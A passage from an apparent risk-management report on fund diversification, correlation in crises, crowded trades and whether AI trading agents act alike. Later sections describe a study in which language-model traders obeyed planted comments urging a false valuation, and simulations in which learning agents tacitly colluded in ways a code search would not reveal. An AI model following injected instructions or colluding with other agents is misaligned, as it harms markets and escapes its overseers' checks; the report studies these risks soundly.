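The result is 1 if a single bet carries all the risk and n if n bets carry equal amounts. But there are many ways to construct uncorrelated bets. If the bets are principal components, the equally weighted example fund coincides with the first component, so the result is 1 at any positive correlation. Portfolio Optimizer's *The Effective Number of Bets* checks this with three assets whose correlation is 0.0001 and still gets 1. Meucci, Santangelo and Deguest propose "minimum-torsion" bets, which stay as close as possible to the original holdings, in *Risk budgeting and diversification based on optimised uncorrelated factors*. For the example fund, these give 4 at any correlation below one. So neither result changes as the fund goes from 6.3% to 9.2%.

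The example fund is an extreme case because it has equal weights and equal correlations, but the minimum-torsion count can also overstate the diversification of real portfolios. Portfolio Optimizer tried it on seven bond funds that all lose value when interest rates rise, and got 6.56 bets out of 7. The effective rank, which applies the same exponential formula to the eigenvalues' shares of their total, was about 2.2.

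| Measure | Correlation 0.2 | Correlation 0.8 | Choices besides the data window |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Average pairwise correlation | 0.20 | 0.80 | How to weight the pairs |
| Largest eigenvalue's share | 40% | 85% | Correlations or covariances |
| Absorption ratio | 40% | 85% | Number of components; correlations or covariances |
| Diversification ratio | 1.58 | 1.08 | None |
| Diversification ratio squared | 2.5 | 1.2 | None |
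| Effective number of bets, principal components | 1 | 1 | How to construct the bets |
| Effective number of bets, minimum torsion | 4 | 4 | How to construct the bets |
| Effective rank | 3.8 | 1.8 | Correlations or covariances |

A computer can recalculate every row each evening, but the implied average correlation and the diversification ratio are the best candidates for daily use because two people with the same data will get the same answer. The largest eigenvalue is worth adding to cover the hidden hedge. The effective number of bets seems better suited to an occasional review, when someone can examine the bets.

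*Spotting co-movement breakdowns with neural networks* describes a faster indicator, developed by Bryan Lim, Stefan Zohren and Stephen Roberts. It uses an autoencoder, a neural network that compresses many returns into a few numbers and then tries to rebuild the returns from those numbers. The network rebuilds them more accurately when assets move together. The indicator did better on five-minute data than on daily data. It can capture relations that principal components miss, but it gives the risk officer one more model to validate.

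### When volatility alone raises the correlation

Measured correlations can rise although the link between two markets has not changed. Suppose a share moves by a fixed fraction of each movement in the market and also has fluctuations of its own. If the market's swings grow and the share's own fluctuations do not, the market accounts for more of the share's movement, and the correlation goes up. Forbes and Rigobon (1999), in *No Contagion, Only Interdependence*, give the size of the effect:

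measured correlation = true correlation × √[(1 + δ) ÷ (1 + δ × true correlation²)]

where δ is the proportional increase in the market's variance. If the variance quadruples, δ is 3, and a true correlation of 0.2 shows up as 0.38. Loretan and English (2000), in *Evaluating changes in correlations during periods of high market volatility*, demonstrate it with 1,000 random pairs of numbers whose true correlation is 0.5. Among the roughly 5% of pairs in which the first number is furthest from zero, the correlation is 0.81. Among the rest it is 0.45.

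The formula also runs backwards:

true correlation = measured correlation ÷ √[1 + δ × (1 − measured correlation²)]

If the risk officer measures a correlation of 0.8 after the variance has quadrupled, the adjusted correlation is 0.55. Higher volatility therefore explains only part of a rise from 0.2 to 0.8. The variance would have to rise about 43-fold to explain all of it.

Forbes and Rigobon applied the adjustment to the Hong Kong crash of October 1997. In the month after the crash began, the average correlation between Hong Kong and 27 other stock markets was 0.53, up from 0.20 before. The usual test found a significant increase, which economists call contagion, in 15 of the markets. After adjustment, the average was 0.32, and only Italy still showed a significant increase. Loretan and English reached a similar conclusion from British and German share prices between 1991 and 1999. Only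 a few of the 34 quarterly correlations fell outside the range that an unchanging relationship would produce.

These results are weaker evidence for stable correlations than they seem. One month is a short sample, and the standard errors of the adjusted correlations ranged from 0.16 to 0.33, so Forbes and Rigobon's test could easily have missed a moderate increase. Corsetti, Pericoli and Sbracia, in *Some Contagion, Some Interdependence*, used a more general test that allows for shocks specific to Hong Kong, and found contagion in five of 17 countries. Loretan and English themselves cite work by François Longin and Bruno Solnik in which correlations match the theory after large rises but exceed it after large falls.

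The adjustment also assumes that the disturbance starts in one market, with no feedback and no unobserved common cause. Trading strategies often break that assumption. Suppose a common factor causes all of the 0.2 correlation in the example fund, and the factor's variance quadruples while every strategy's sensitivity to it stays the same. Each strategy's volatility rises from 10% to 12.6%, the correlation rises to 0.5, and the fund's volatility rises to 10%. The adjustment lowers the correlation only to 0.42, still above the original 0.2, so the risk officer would wrongly conclude that the strategies had become more closely linked, when only the factor's variance had changed. If the factor is known, it is better to estimate each strategy's sensitivity to it directly.

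Even then, the alarm is false only in the sense that the strategies have not changed, so nobody needs to search for a fault in the policy. But the fund is at 10%, above its limit, and the unadjusted correlation is the right one for calculating that figure. Loretan and English advise risk managers never to test a portfolio against high volatility without including the higher correlations that normally come with it.

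A risk officer who looks only at the worst 5% of market days can make the opposite error and underestimate the correlation. The market falls sharply on all of those days, so its returns vary little among them, which lowers the measured correlation. If returns follow a bell curve, a true correlation of 0.2 would measure about 0.08. A measured correlation of 0.2 on those days therefore suggests that the strategies are more closely linked in a crash, even though the figure looks normal.

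Switching to eigenvalues does not help. Rigobon, who co-invented the absorption ratio, lists principal components in *Contagion, spillover and interdependence* among the techniques that changes in volatility can bias.

### Noise in large correlation matrices

Correlation estimates from short samples contain spurious patterns. If the true correlation is 0.2, an estimate from 250 days of data will fall between about 0.08 and 0.32 in 19 cases out of 20. With 20 days of data, that range widens to about −0.27 to 0.59.

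Large matrices have a further problem. Fifty assets have 1,225 pairs, and principal component analysis looks for the combination in which the errors line up best. Even when the assets are independent, so that every true eigenvalue is 1, the sample will produce some that are larger and some that are smaller, as *Noise Dressing of Financial Correlation Matrices* points out. The Marchenko–Pastur law gives the limits for N independent assets and T days:

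limits = (1 ± √(N ÷ T))²

With 50 independent assets and 250 days of data, chance alone spreads the eigenvalues of the sample correlation matrix from about 0.31 to 2.09, although their true value is 1. A risk officer who finds an eigenvalue of 1.9 therefore has no evidence of a common influence. Sampling error also inflates the absorption ratio, which is the share of variance held by the largest components. The ten largest of the 50 components should hold 20% of the variance, but in such a sample they will hold about 34%. Comparisons with the baseline are valid only if both figures use the same number of assets and days.

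The law assumes that assets are independent, but most are correlated to some degree. *Correlation matrix of equi-correlated normal population* (2022) studies the case in which all true correlations are equal and finds that the noise follows a scaled version of the law. If they are all 0.2, the largest eigenvalue will be near 10.8 and the upper limit for the noise will fall by a fifth, from about 2.1 to about 1.68. A second common influence with an eigenvalue of 1.9 would then be real, but under the unscaled limit it would be mistaken for noise. Extreme returns can cause the opposite error by pushing pure noise above the limit.

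Shortening the window makes the estimates react faster, but it can leave fewer days than assets. With T days, the matrix then has at most T − 1 eigenvalues above zero, as *Analysis of the Principal Components of Correlation Matrices* (2026) explains. With 50 assets and 20 days there are 19, which leaves 31 independent combinations of assets that appear to carry no risk. An autonomous system that minimises estimated risk will buy those combinations.

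The danger is milder with longer samples, but it remains. According to *Noise Dressing*, the smallest eigenvalues, which determine the least risky portfolio, are the most sensitive to noise. With 250 days of data, random matrix theory implies that the portfolio with the lowest estimated volatility will be about 25% more volatile than estimated if there are 50 assets, and about 67% more if there are 100. The risk officer can look for this gap by comparing the system's predicted volatility with the volatility that followed. A persistent gap in calm markets suggests that the estimates are noisy, in which case the fund has less diversification to lose than its reports imply.

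### What happened in past episodes of stress

Salkunrakentaja's *Miksi hajautettu sijoitussalkku murtuu kriiseissä?* (2026), an article on a Finnish investment site, describes the idea that all correlations go to one in a crisis as simplified but not far from the truth. It cites research by the investment firm Two Sigma, in which correlations between asset classes rose from about 0.4 to nearly 0.7 in 2008. That increase alone would raise the volatility of a portfolio of 12 holdings of equal size and volatility by 27%. In a model portfolio of 12 asset classes, all except cash lost money in October 2008.

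Smaller crises have also raised correlations sharply. Loretan and English report that the average correlation between the yield spreads of selected bonds rose from 0.11 in early 1998 to 0.37 after Russia's default that August. Higher volatility alone could explain this increase only if the variance had risen about 13-fold.

The best-documented recent change in correlation is between stocks and government bonds. Adrian, Kramer and Malik (2026), in *Stock-Bond Diversification Offers Less Protection From Market Selloffs*, find that bonds usually rose when stocks fell until around the end of 2019, but that the two have since increasingly fallen together in sharp sell-offs. MSCI's *Scenario Analysis* (2026) identifies two episodes, in April 2025 and January 2026, when American stocks, government bonds and the dollar all fell at once. The International Monetary Fund observed joint falls in stocks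 and long-term bonds again after war began in the Middle East in early 2026. Allianz's *When bonds stop hedging equities* puts the stock-bond correlation since mid-2022 at 0.77. If stocks have 16% volatility and bonds 6%, a rise in correlation from −0.3 to 0.77 increases the volatility of a portfolio of 60% stocks and 40% bonds from 9.2% to 11.5%.

Bonds still work as a hedge in some crises. Daily Sabah's *Where can investors hide when traditional safe havens fail?* reports that investors bought American government bonds for safety when markets fell in November 2026. The strategists it quotes say that fear of recession tends to help bonds, while fear of inflation hurts them along with stocks. Gold, another traditional refuge, fell with stocks in March and late October 2026. A system that learned its correlations from one of these kinds of shock may be badly prepared for the other, which is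 a reason to test it with more than one stressed correlation matrix.

Different trading strategies also lost money together in October 2026. In September, computer-driven funds that bet on and against shares had gained 3.46% on average, while funds run by human stock-pickers lost 0.55%, according to CNA's *Hedge funds struggle for September gains as rate, AI swings bite*. On 22 October, when technology shares fell sharply, the computer-driven funds lost 1.3% and the stock-pickers 1.4%. Multi-strategy funds, which spread money over many separate teams to avoid losing on all of them at once, lost 1.9%. These October figures are Goldman Sachs estimates reported in The Business Times' *Hedge funds log widest daily drawdown since Covid in stock rout*. *Inflows Do Not Diversify a Crowded Book* (2026) adds that all three groups lost more than 0.8% on the same day four times in 2026, which had not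 happened between the pandemic and the end of 2025.

Joint losses of a given size also become more frequent when volatility rises and correlation stays the same, so the count alone does not prove compression. Averaging over many funds cancels what is particular to each fund and leaves what they share, so two group averages will be more closely correlated than two individual funds. The October losses are therefore good evidence of a common influence but a poor guide to how closely two strategies within one firm would move.

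Evidence that these measures give early warning is mixed. Kritzman and colleagues found that sharp rises in the absorption ratio tended to come before large falls in American share prices. Apps (2020), in *Application of the Absorption Ratio to Illustrate Financial Connectedness and Interlinkages*, tested the ratio on ten European banks and insurers and found no early warning. One component already explained 70% to 80% of their variance, which may have left the ratio little room to rise. Low readings also offer little reassurance. In March 2026 the BIS, an international bank that serves central banks, noted that the volatility of single shares had risen far more than that of share indices. That happens when shares offset one another, so correlations looked low only months before October. It seems safest to treat all these measures as descriptions of the fund's present diversification, not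 as forecasts.

### Separate strategies that make one bet

An autonomous system can lose its diversification through its own decisions even if market correlations don't change. For example, if shares in chip makers have risen for months, a trend rule might buy them because of the rise, a language-model agent because the news is favourable, and an earnings model because analysts have raised their forecasts. The system then holds the same shares through all three strategies, although their code and data differ.

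The correlation of past returns rises slowly when two strategies start holding the same positions. Suppose two strategies have had a correlation of 0.2 for a year and then hold identical positions for five days. At steady volatility, their correlation over 250 days will be about 0.22. The risk officer can detect the overlap much sooner by taking the positions each strategy holds today, calculating what they would have earned on each of the past 250 days, and correlating the two series. If the positions are identical, this correlation is 1 immediately. The method fails for strategies that close all their positions before the evening, unless the officer uses positions recorded during the day.

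Names and categories don't reliably show which investments will move together. *Quant funds look to AI to master correlations* reports that when Data Capital Management had an algorithm group its holdings by behaviour instead of asset class, 30% of the securities changed group. In some conditions, gold and biotechnology shares both became more sensitive to interest rates. The article also mentions funds whose usually complementary trading programmes had unexpectedly begun to move together.

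Forecasts can converge before positions do, especially if limits or trading costs slow the system down. If two models each forecast returns for the same 500 shares, the risk officer can correlate the two lists every day without any price history. For models whose forecasts vary equally, the square of the diversification ratio again gives a rough count:

independent forecasts = number of models ÷ (1 + (number of models − 1) × average correlation)

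Ten models with an average correlation of 0.7 amount to about 1.4 independent forecasts. If the figure was 2.7 at approval, when the average correlation was 0.3, something has made the models' forecasts more alike. The models may have been retrained on the same recent data, or several agents may now use the same language model. The officer can switch off one input at a time in a test copy to see which one changes most of the forecasts.

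Correlating the models' errors instead works badly for daily returns, although it would allow for the fact that good models ought to agree. If a share typically moves by 2% a day and the forecasts vary by only 0.2%, each model's error is almost the same as the return, so two unrelated models will have errors with a correlation of about 0.99.

Agreement between the models can be justified. If there is good evidence that prices will fall, all four strategies in the example fund should sell. The mistake is to size their positions as though the strategies were still separate. With correlations of 0.8, the system would have to shrink every position by about 31% to keep the fund's volatility at 6.3%.

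## Crowding and AI agents that trade alike

Crowding means that many independent investors hold similar positions that they may have to sell at the same time. A fund can balance its own strategies well and still lose heavily when other investors sell the same assets. Its own records don't show who else holds those assets or how much those investors have borrowed.

### How one forced sale leads to others

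Suppose five funds each hold $200 million of the same stock, which has a normal daily trading volume of $100 million. Each fund put in $50 million of capital and borrowed the rest, so its leverage is 4. One fund has lost money elsewhere. Its lender makes a margin call, a demand for more cash or collateral at short notice, and the fund sells its whole holding at once. If every $100 million of sales lowers the price by 2%, the price falls by 4%.

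The other four funds have each lost $8 million and now have $42 million of capital behind $192 million of shares, which is leverage of 4.6. To get back to 4, each must sell $24 million. In general,

share of the position to sell = (leverage − 1) × fall in price

Their combined sales of $96 million lower the price by another 1.9%, which leads to further, smaller sales. The price settles about 7% below where it began. Each of the four has lost 26% of its capital, although nothing has changed at the company whose shares they hold.

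| Leverage of the other four funds | Price effect of $100m of sales | Total fall in price | Capital lost by each |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1.42 | 2% | 4.3% | 6% |
| 4 | 2% | 7% | 26% |
| 4 | 4% | 22% | 67% |

Doubling the price effect of each sale, which is plausible when buyers withdraw, roughly triples the fall. This arithmetic can't predict an actual crash, because real funds own many shares and their lenders set different limits. But it shows why a risk officer would want to know how much the other holders own, how much they have borrowed, and how far their sales would move the price. An autonomous system with a volatility target may join the selling before any lender asks it to.

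Many funds also sell short, which means borrowing shares, selling them and buying them back later, hoping the price will have fallen. When such a fund has to reduce its positions, it sells the shares it owns and buys back the ones it has shorted. This lowers the price of the shares it owned and raises the price of those it shorted, so a fund with similar positions loses on both, possibly on a day when the market index hardly moves.

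### August 2007 and July 2026

Aldridge and Krawciw regard August 2007 as the closest precedent for crowding among AI agents. Over a few days, funds that used statistical models to buy some shares and short others lost money together. Amir Khandani and Andrew Lo, who studied the episode that year, concluded that the managers of one or more large portfolios of this kind had to reduce their positions quickly. Those trades moved prices against many separately managed funds that had built similar portfolios but had no formal connection to the sellers. Khandani and Lo inferred the forced sale from the pattern of losses, so the identity of the first seller remains a guess.

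People chose the positions in the 2026 case, which did not involve an autonomous system. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, founded the hedge fund Situational Awareness in 2024 to bet on the growth of AI. It bought shares in chip makers, memory makers, data-centre owners and power companies, and shorted software companies that AI might displace. The fund had eight employees, four of them on the investment side, according to The Decoder's *Aschenbrenner's AI thesis could be correct, his timing and leverage were not*. The fund gained 439% in the first half of 2026, with leverage on its listed holdings that Aldridge and Krawciw put as high as 4.

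AI shares began to fall around 10 July, and many lost 30% or more in two weeks. The short positions in software also lost money. On 30 July, The Business Times' *Citadel buys most of hedge fund Situational Awareness’ stock holdings* (2026) reported that the fund had sold most of its listed shares to Citadel, a much larger hedge fund, because it had to raise capital or give up the portfolio. Mint's *Ken Griffin's Citadel sheds over $4 billion of Situational Awareness' bets* puts the portfolio's loss in July at 67% and the value of the listed shares at $16 billion. Citadel paid more than 10% below market prices, according to NDTV Profit's *Citadel Sold More Than 80% Of Situational Awareness Bets*.

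Reports differ on the fund's size. The Business Times puts it at about $20 billion, The Daily Upside's *Citadel’s Flagship Fund Delivers Standout Gains After Buying Situational’s Distressed Book* (2026) at $24 billion, and NDTV Profit at $45 billion, which The Decoder describes as the peak. Some of these figures may include borrowed money. On the day of the sale, it was unclear whether lenders had made margin calls, though NDTV Profit wrote in August that the fund had been facing them. The loss is better established. IBTimes UK's *AI Hedge Fund Lost 65% in One Quarter* (2026) cites an investor letter reporting a 65% loss for the third quarter and an 88.5% gain for the year to September.

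The trade appears to have been crowded. Asia-focused funds that buy and short shares lost an average of 18.6% in July through the 28th, according to Goldman Sachs figures in The Business Times. Morgan Stanley told clients that stock-picking funds were selling AI shares and buying back shorts in roughly equal amounts, as funds do when they shrink. But these losses came before the sale to Citadel, so Situational Awareness may have suffered from other funds' selling as much as it contributed to it.

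The rebound suggests that forced selling had pushed prices too low. The Daily Upside reports that over five trading days after the sale, the data-centre company CoreWeave rose by 47% and the memory makers SanDisk and SK Hynix by 33% and 19%. But Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft reaffirmed their spending on AI at around the same time, so it is unclear how much of the rise was a recovery from forced selling and how much was a response to that news.

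Evidence from a larger sample is similar. Market Business News' *Crowded hedge fund trades can deepen market falls, IMF research finds* (2026) summarises a chapter published in October by the International Monetary Fund. In past periods of stress, the shares most exposed to crowded hedge-fund positions were about ten percentage points more volatile than the least exposed, and their peak-to-trough falls were four percentage points deeper. The effects were stronger where funds had also borrowed heavily. Part of the gap may reflect the funds' preference for volatile shares, which would have fallen further anyway. The stronger effects with heavy borrowing are harder to explain by that preference and are consistent with forced sales.

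### What a firm can measure

The most direct measure is the overlap between two sets of holdings:

overlap = Σᵢ min(share of fund A in asset i, share of fund B in asset i)

If fund A has 40% in a chip maker, 30% in a memory maker and 30% in a power company, and fund B has 20% in the chip maker, 50% in the memory maker and 30% in cash, the overlap is 20% + 30% = 50%. For funds with short positions, which count as negative numbers, a better formula is

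similarity = Σᵢ aᵢbᵢ ÷ √(Σᵢ aᵢ² × Σᵢ bᵢ²)

where aᵢ and bᵢ are the two funds' positions in asset i. It gives 1 for portfolios in the same proportions and −1 for exact opposites. A fund that owns chip makers and shorts an equal amount of software has a similarity of 0.71 with a fund that only owns the same chip makers.

The other fund's holdings are difficult to get. Large American managers disclose theirs each quarter, but late and without short positions. NDTV Profit's *He Wrote A Seminal AI Paper At 24* (2026) describes a November filing which showed that Situational Awareness had gone back into AI shares by the end of September. All the holdings that CNBC analysed had fallen since then. The filing listed a stake of more than $440 million in SharonAI, an Australian data-centre company whose shares lost 58% in October alone, but it could not show whether the fund still owned the stake. A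 risk officer who calculated the overlap on the day the filing appeared would have been using positions about six weeks old.

Overlap also misses funds that make the same bet through different shares. A fund that owns SK Hynix and one that owns SanDisk have no overlap, though both depend on the price of memory chips. The officer can look for this by removing known influences from the returns and checking whether what is left still moves together. The usual method is a regression for each fund or strategy:

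return = constant + Σₖ sensitivityₖ × factorₖ + residual

The factors might be the whole market, interest rates, and the difference between large and small companies. With the market as the only factor, the correlation between the residuals of A and B is

(c_AB − c_AM × c_BM) ÷ √[(1 − c_AM²) × (1 − c_BM²)]

where c is the correlation between two sets of returns and M is the market. Suppose each fund has a correlation of 0.6 with the market. If their correlation with each other is 0.5, the residual correlation is 0.22, and if that rises to 0.7 the residual correlation becomes 0.53. Since the market accounts for 0.36 of the correlation in both cases, something else has drawn the funds together. Other funds rarely publish daily returns, so the officer may have to use an index of hedge funds, or a basket of the shares they most often disclose.

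The choice of factors can hide crowding. If the officer had included a factor for AI shares in July 2026, the residuals might have looked unrelated, because that factor would have absorbed the crowded bet. It is worth running the regression twice, once with broad factors and once with the themes that are popular at the time. Even then, crowding may barely show in returns until someone has to sell.

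Falling profits can be another sign of crowding. Aldridge and Krawciw describe research by Antoine Didisheim and colleagues on a strategy that uses language models to turn news articles into forecasts for shares. Its Sharpe ratio, which is its return above the interest rate divided by its volatility, ranged between about 2.1 and 4.5 over rolling five-year periods and drifted down to between 2.1 and 2.5 in the years after 2018. Didisheim and colleagues attribute the decline to the spread of similar tools among asset managers. This is a reasonable explanation for the lower profits, because prices adjust quickly when many people read the news quickly. But the Sharpe ratio doesn't show whether those managers also held positions they would have to sell together.

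### Time to liquidate

Liquidation time is how long a fund needs to sell a position without taking more than a chosen share of the market's volume:

days = position ÷ (share of volume × daily volume)

A fund with a $200 million position in a share that trades $100 million a day, with its sales capped at a tenth of volume, needs 200 ÷ (0.1 × 100) = 20 days to sell. If five funds hold equal positions and each sells a tenth of the volume, all of them finish in 20 days, but together they make up half of the trading, and the price will probably fall much further. Keeping their combined sales to a tenth of volume would limit each fund to $2 million a day and take 100 days, but the cap applies only to each fund's own orders, and nothing makes the five share it.

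A firm rarely knows how many others will sell. It can record how long selling its position would take with one, two and five holders selling, which here is 20, 40 and 100 days, and compare those times with how long its lenders allow. A margin call may be due the next day, and with five holders selling, one day of capped sales raises only 1% of the position's value. An autonomous system that checks only its own orders against daily volume will use the 20-day figure, however many similar systems hold the share.

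An estimate of selling time based on calm-market volume can be wrong in either direction. If buyers withdraw and volume halves, a sale estimated at 100 days would take 200. Panic selling can also increase volume, which shortens the calculated time just as the cost of selling rises. The officer therefore needs an estimate of that cost as well as the number of days.

Citadel's resale of the Situational Awareness portfolio shows how fast a skilled seller can sell in good conditions. By 21 August, about three weeks after the purchase, Citadel had shed more than 80% of the portfolio's risk, partly through nearly 100 block trades (large sales arranged with particular buyers) worth over $4 billion. Those trades covered only about a quarter of the $16 billion portfolio, so ordinary trades or hedges presumably accounted for much of the rest of the reduction, although Mint attributes all of it to the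 block trades. Citadel was also under no pressure to sell, and prices were recovering. Situational Awareness wanted to be out within a day and gave up more than 10%, or as much as $1.6 billion if the discount applied to all $16 billion.

### Whether different language models trade alike

The funds that used similar models in 2007 had to build them separately. Firms that use language models may rent the same few from the same vendors, and even models from different vendors may have learned to interpret a situation the same way. *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (Ross, So and colleagues, 2026) examines this possibility. Andrew Lo, who worked on the 2007 study, is a co-author.

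They divide each agent's trade into two parts. If a share is worth $120 and trades at $100, the corrective part is the buying that responds to the $20 gap. The residual is everything else, such as a reaction to the recent trend or to an analyst's comment. A residual needn't be a mistake. What matters for the market is whether the residuals of different agents cancel. If N agents have residuals with variance σ² and an average correlation of ρ, then

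variance of the average residual = (1 − ρ) × σ² ÷ N + ρ × σ²

Adding agents shrinks the first term but does not change the second. The formula has the same form as the one for the example fund's variance, with agents in place of strategies.

To estimate ρ, Ross and colleagues gave seven language models 64 trading scenarios that varied the gap between price and value, the recent trend, the volatility and the analysts' views. They gave each model every scenario five times and averaged the five answers. For each model, they regressed its trades on the gap and kept the part that the gap did not explain. They then calculated the correlation between these remainders for each of the 21 pairs of models.

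The variance of a single model's residual was 0.021, of which averaging across models cannot remove 0.010, implying a correlation of about 0.48. The average residual of a hundred agents with this correlation would have a variance of 0.0101, compared with about 0.0002 if the agents were independent.

More capable models were more alike. Ross and colleagues measured capability by scores on MMLU-Pro, a set of exam questions, and by ratings from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare two models' answers. Across the 21 pairs of models, a regression on the pair's average MMLU-Pro score and whether the two shared a vendor explained 58% of the variation in correlation. The same regression with Arena ratings explained 47%. In both, capability was statistically significant and sharing a vendor was not. They conclude that buying models from several vendors does not address the main cause of correlated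 failure.

The evidence for that conclusion is weak. Each model appears in six of the 21 pairs, so the pairs are not independent observations and the stated significance is probably overstated. The appendix lists eight models, two from each of four companies, so any seven of them include only three same-vendor pairs, and a test on so few could easily miss a real effect.

The link with capability also has a less worrying reading. The regression removes only the response to the gap, so two models that both react sensibly to an analyst's view will have correlated residuals. Weaker models may answer more erratically, and random errors lower a correlation. If better models make smaller errors as well as more similar ones, the product ρ × σ² could fall. Ross and colleagues acknowledge that capability may affect both, but they report the product for all the models together, not separately for weaker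 and stronger ones.

They then placed language-model traders in a simulated market for one asset, with a market maker and traders who bought and sold at random. A market maker quotes prices at which it will buy and sell. The asset's true value started at 100, jumped to 120 after a third of the 100 rounds, and dropped to 90 after two thirds. In each run, all the language-model traders used the same model. As they replaced the random traders, the average distance between price and true value fell steadily.

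With no random traders left, the distance was about 1.3 for Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite, 1.7 for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 2.1 for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Sonnet 4.6 had the highest capability scores of the three but did worst, because it traded most cautiously on the gap. Agreement among agents isn't harmful in itself, since it moves the price to where it should be when they all receive a sound estimate of value.

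The result reversed when the shared information was false. In every round, every agent received eight comments claiming that the estimate of fair value was 25% to 30% too high and telling it to trade on a lower figure. Pricing errors rose with the share of language-model traders and reached five to seven times the baseline when they were the only traders. This happened because an agent that follows the comments values the asset at only about 92 to 96 after its true value rises to 120. That is below the old price of 100, so the agent sells even though the value has risen. Only 54% of Haiku's orders and 42% of Sonnet's pushed the price towards the true value, compared with all of both models' orders when the comments were neutral.

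These comments were a severe test because they were unanimous, repeated and phrased as an instruction. The experiment therefore partly measures how readily the agents follow instructions. It seems to be fair evidence that agents with a common news source can all be wrong at once, but it does not show how often real news would mislead them so completely.

The simulations have other limits. They used one asset with a simple rule for price changes, and only three to five random seeds per condition, where a seed fixes the random events of one run. Each run used a single model, so none tested how a mixture of vendors would behave. Ross and colleagues also did not vary the number of agents, which they say remains to be tested. All the agents started with the same cash and shares, so they reached their limits at similar moments, and the paper identifies this as the main source of correlation between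 different kinds of model in its market. The simulations also did not include lenders who call in loans. They model agents that misjudge value together, whereas the funds in 2007 and 2026 had to sell regardless of what they thought the shares were worth.

A firm can repeat the first experiment with its own system. Putting 64 scenarios to seven models five times each takes 2,240 questions, which costs little. If the system's residuals are highly correlated with those of the models that competitors probably use, the officer should assume more sellers when calculating the liquidation time. Changing the vendor removes only the similarity that comes from the model, so the influence of a shared news feed remains. The firm can test for that influence by repeating the questions without the feed.

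### What the two-agent simulation assumes

Aldridge and Krawciw offer a much simpler picture, in which two agents' chance of losing money in the same period rises from 39.2% in calm markets to 79.3% in stress. Each agent's return is

return = average + β × shared signal + √(1 − β²) × the agent's own noise

and the correlation between the two agents is β². A larger β means that each depends more on the same public signal, such as a news feed.

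The two percentages are targets that Aldridge and Krawciw openly chose, not findings. They then solved for the average and β that would produce them. In calm markets, each agent loses money in 60% of periods and the correlation is 0.21. In stress, the figures are 85% and 0.81. Changing only the correlation would raise the chance of a joint loss from 39% to about 50%, while changing only the individual chance of a loss would raise it to about 73%. Most of the increase therefore comes from the assumption that each agent loses money more often in stress, and would occur even if the agents acted independently.

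The model still illustrates that a firm can't observe β from its own records, because β depends on what others are reading. It does not provide a credible estimate of how much AI agents add to joint losses.

### Agents that learn from one another

Agents may also become alike because each adapts to the others. Winston Dou, Itay Goldstein and Yan Ji studied informed traders that use reinforcement learning in a simulated market. According to Aldridge and Krawciw, the agents sustained higher profits than competition would allow, without agreement, communication or intent.

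The agents reached this outcome in two ways. In the first, each agent trades gently on its private information while the price behaves as expected, but trades aggressively for a time if the price suggests that another agent has traded too heavily. The threat of this response restrains all of them. In the second, which involves no threat, an agent that happens to lose money on an aggressive trade while learning may never try that kind of trade again. If all the agents learn this way, they all become too cautious. In both cases, prices reflect less information and the market becomes less liquid.

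Agents that have learned to collude respond too weakly to their own forecasts, and the firm can measure this even though a search of messages or code would find no conspiracy. The risk officer can measure how much the position changes for each 0.1% of forecast return and compare that with the baseline. If the response has halved while trading costs and risk limits are the same, the system has learned to trade less aggressively. There may be a good reason for this, such as less reliable forecasts, so the change justifies an investigation but does not prove collusion. The evidence for learned collusion in trading so far comes from models and simulations, not live markets.

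Later work by Dou and others, which Aldridge and Krawciw also cite, extends the question to bubbles. Depending on the market, learning agents either failed to coordinate, which steadied prices, or learned to ride the bubble together.

Aldridge (2026), in *Learning AI Agents, Market Makers, and Stress in Automated Markets*, asks which statistics would reveal such herding. The setting is an automated market maker, a program on crypto exchanges that sets the price by formula from the amounts of two assets in a pool. In its simplest version, the model is

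return = β × direction of the last return + news

Here β measures feedback between trades, whereas in the two-agent simulation it measured dependence on a shared signal. It is positive when traders who follow the last move dominate and negative when traders who bet against it dominate. News has a standard deviation of s.

A herding market and a stabilising one with the same size of β have exactly the same volatility, value at risk, expected shortfall and trading volume, but their returns come in a different order. If β equals s, a fall follows a fall 84% of the time in the herding market and 16% of the time in the stabilising one. Runs of falling prices last 6.3 periods on average in the first and 1.2 in the second. This contrast depends on strong feedback and on counting every fall. If β is 0.8 of s and only falls larger than s count, the average runs last 1.7 and 1.04 periods.

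A simple test is to count how often a return has the same sign as the one before it, and to suspect herding if the share is above half. A sufficient number of observations is

9 × (s ÷ β)² × ln(1 ÷ acceptable chance of error)

For a 5% chance of error, that is 27 periods when β equals s and about 2,700 when β is a tenth of s. Feedback in real markets may be weaker still. Aldridge reports no detectable net feedback in two years of hourly prices for three crypto tokens. Bad hours did cluster, but this was because volatile periods persist, which the model leaves out.

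A herding system that sells half of its maximum holding after every bad period is out of the market after two such periods, so its own spells of loss are short. This makes the system look safe in the firm's risk report, even though its sales help prolong the fall for everyone else. The officer can check for herding by recording the share of the system's trades that go in the same direction as the last price move.

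Agents that seek only profit do not correct the herd in this model. Each does better by trading ahead of the herd's predictable orders, and the gain grows as more agents do the same, so participation tends towards nearly all or nearly none. In one simulation with learning agents, the share of traders doing this fell to under 1% when it started at 15%, and rose to 98% when it started at 40%. The result applies to a market with no outside price to anchor it. Shares that trade on several exchanges have such an anchor, and traders can profit when a price strays from it by trading in ways that bring the price back.

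Market makers can steady the herd because traders pay them to take the other side, but they leave suddenly. In Aldridge's example, they withdraw when the capital following the herd passes 0.51 units and return only after it drops below 0.21. A liquidation time calculated just before capital reached 0.51 would be too short once the market makers left.

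## How the system behaves as uncertainty rises

A fund that reduces its positions before market makers withdraw has less to sell in a falling market. Whether an autonomous system does this depends partly on how it responds to model uncertainty, which is doubt about whether its forecasts are right. Model uncertainty and volatility both tend to rise in a crisis, but forecasts can also go wrong in a calm market, and a volatility target then leaves every position at full size.

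### Why doubt about a forecast should shrink a position

Suppose a system expects an index fund to return 4% more than cash over the next year, with 20% volatility. The result may differ from 4% because prices move at random, or because 4% was the wrong average to expect. If the two errors are independent, their variances add up. For an investor who penalises variance in proportion to risk aversion, the best share of capital to invest is

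exposure = expected return ÷ (risk aversion × (return variance + variance of the estimated mean))

The last term is the square of the mean's standard error, the typical distance between the estimated average and the true one. With risk aversion of 2, the exposures are:

| Standard error of the mean | Years of data needed | Exposure |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | Unlimited | 0.04 ÷ (2 × 0.04) = 0.50 |
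| 10% | 4 | 0.04 ÷ (2 × 0.05) = 0.40 |
| 20% | 1 | 0.04 ÷ (2 × 0.08) = 0.25 |

The year counts come from the standard error of the average, which is volatility divided by the square root of the number of years. They are optimistic because they assume that the true average never changed.

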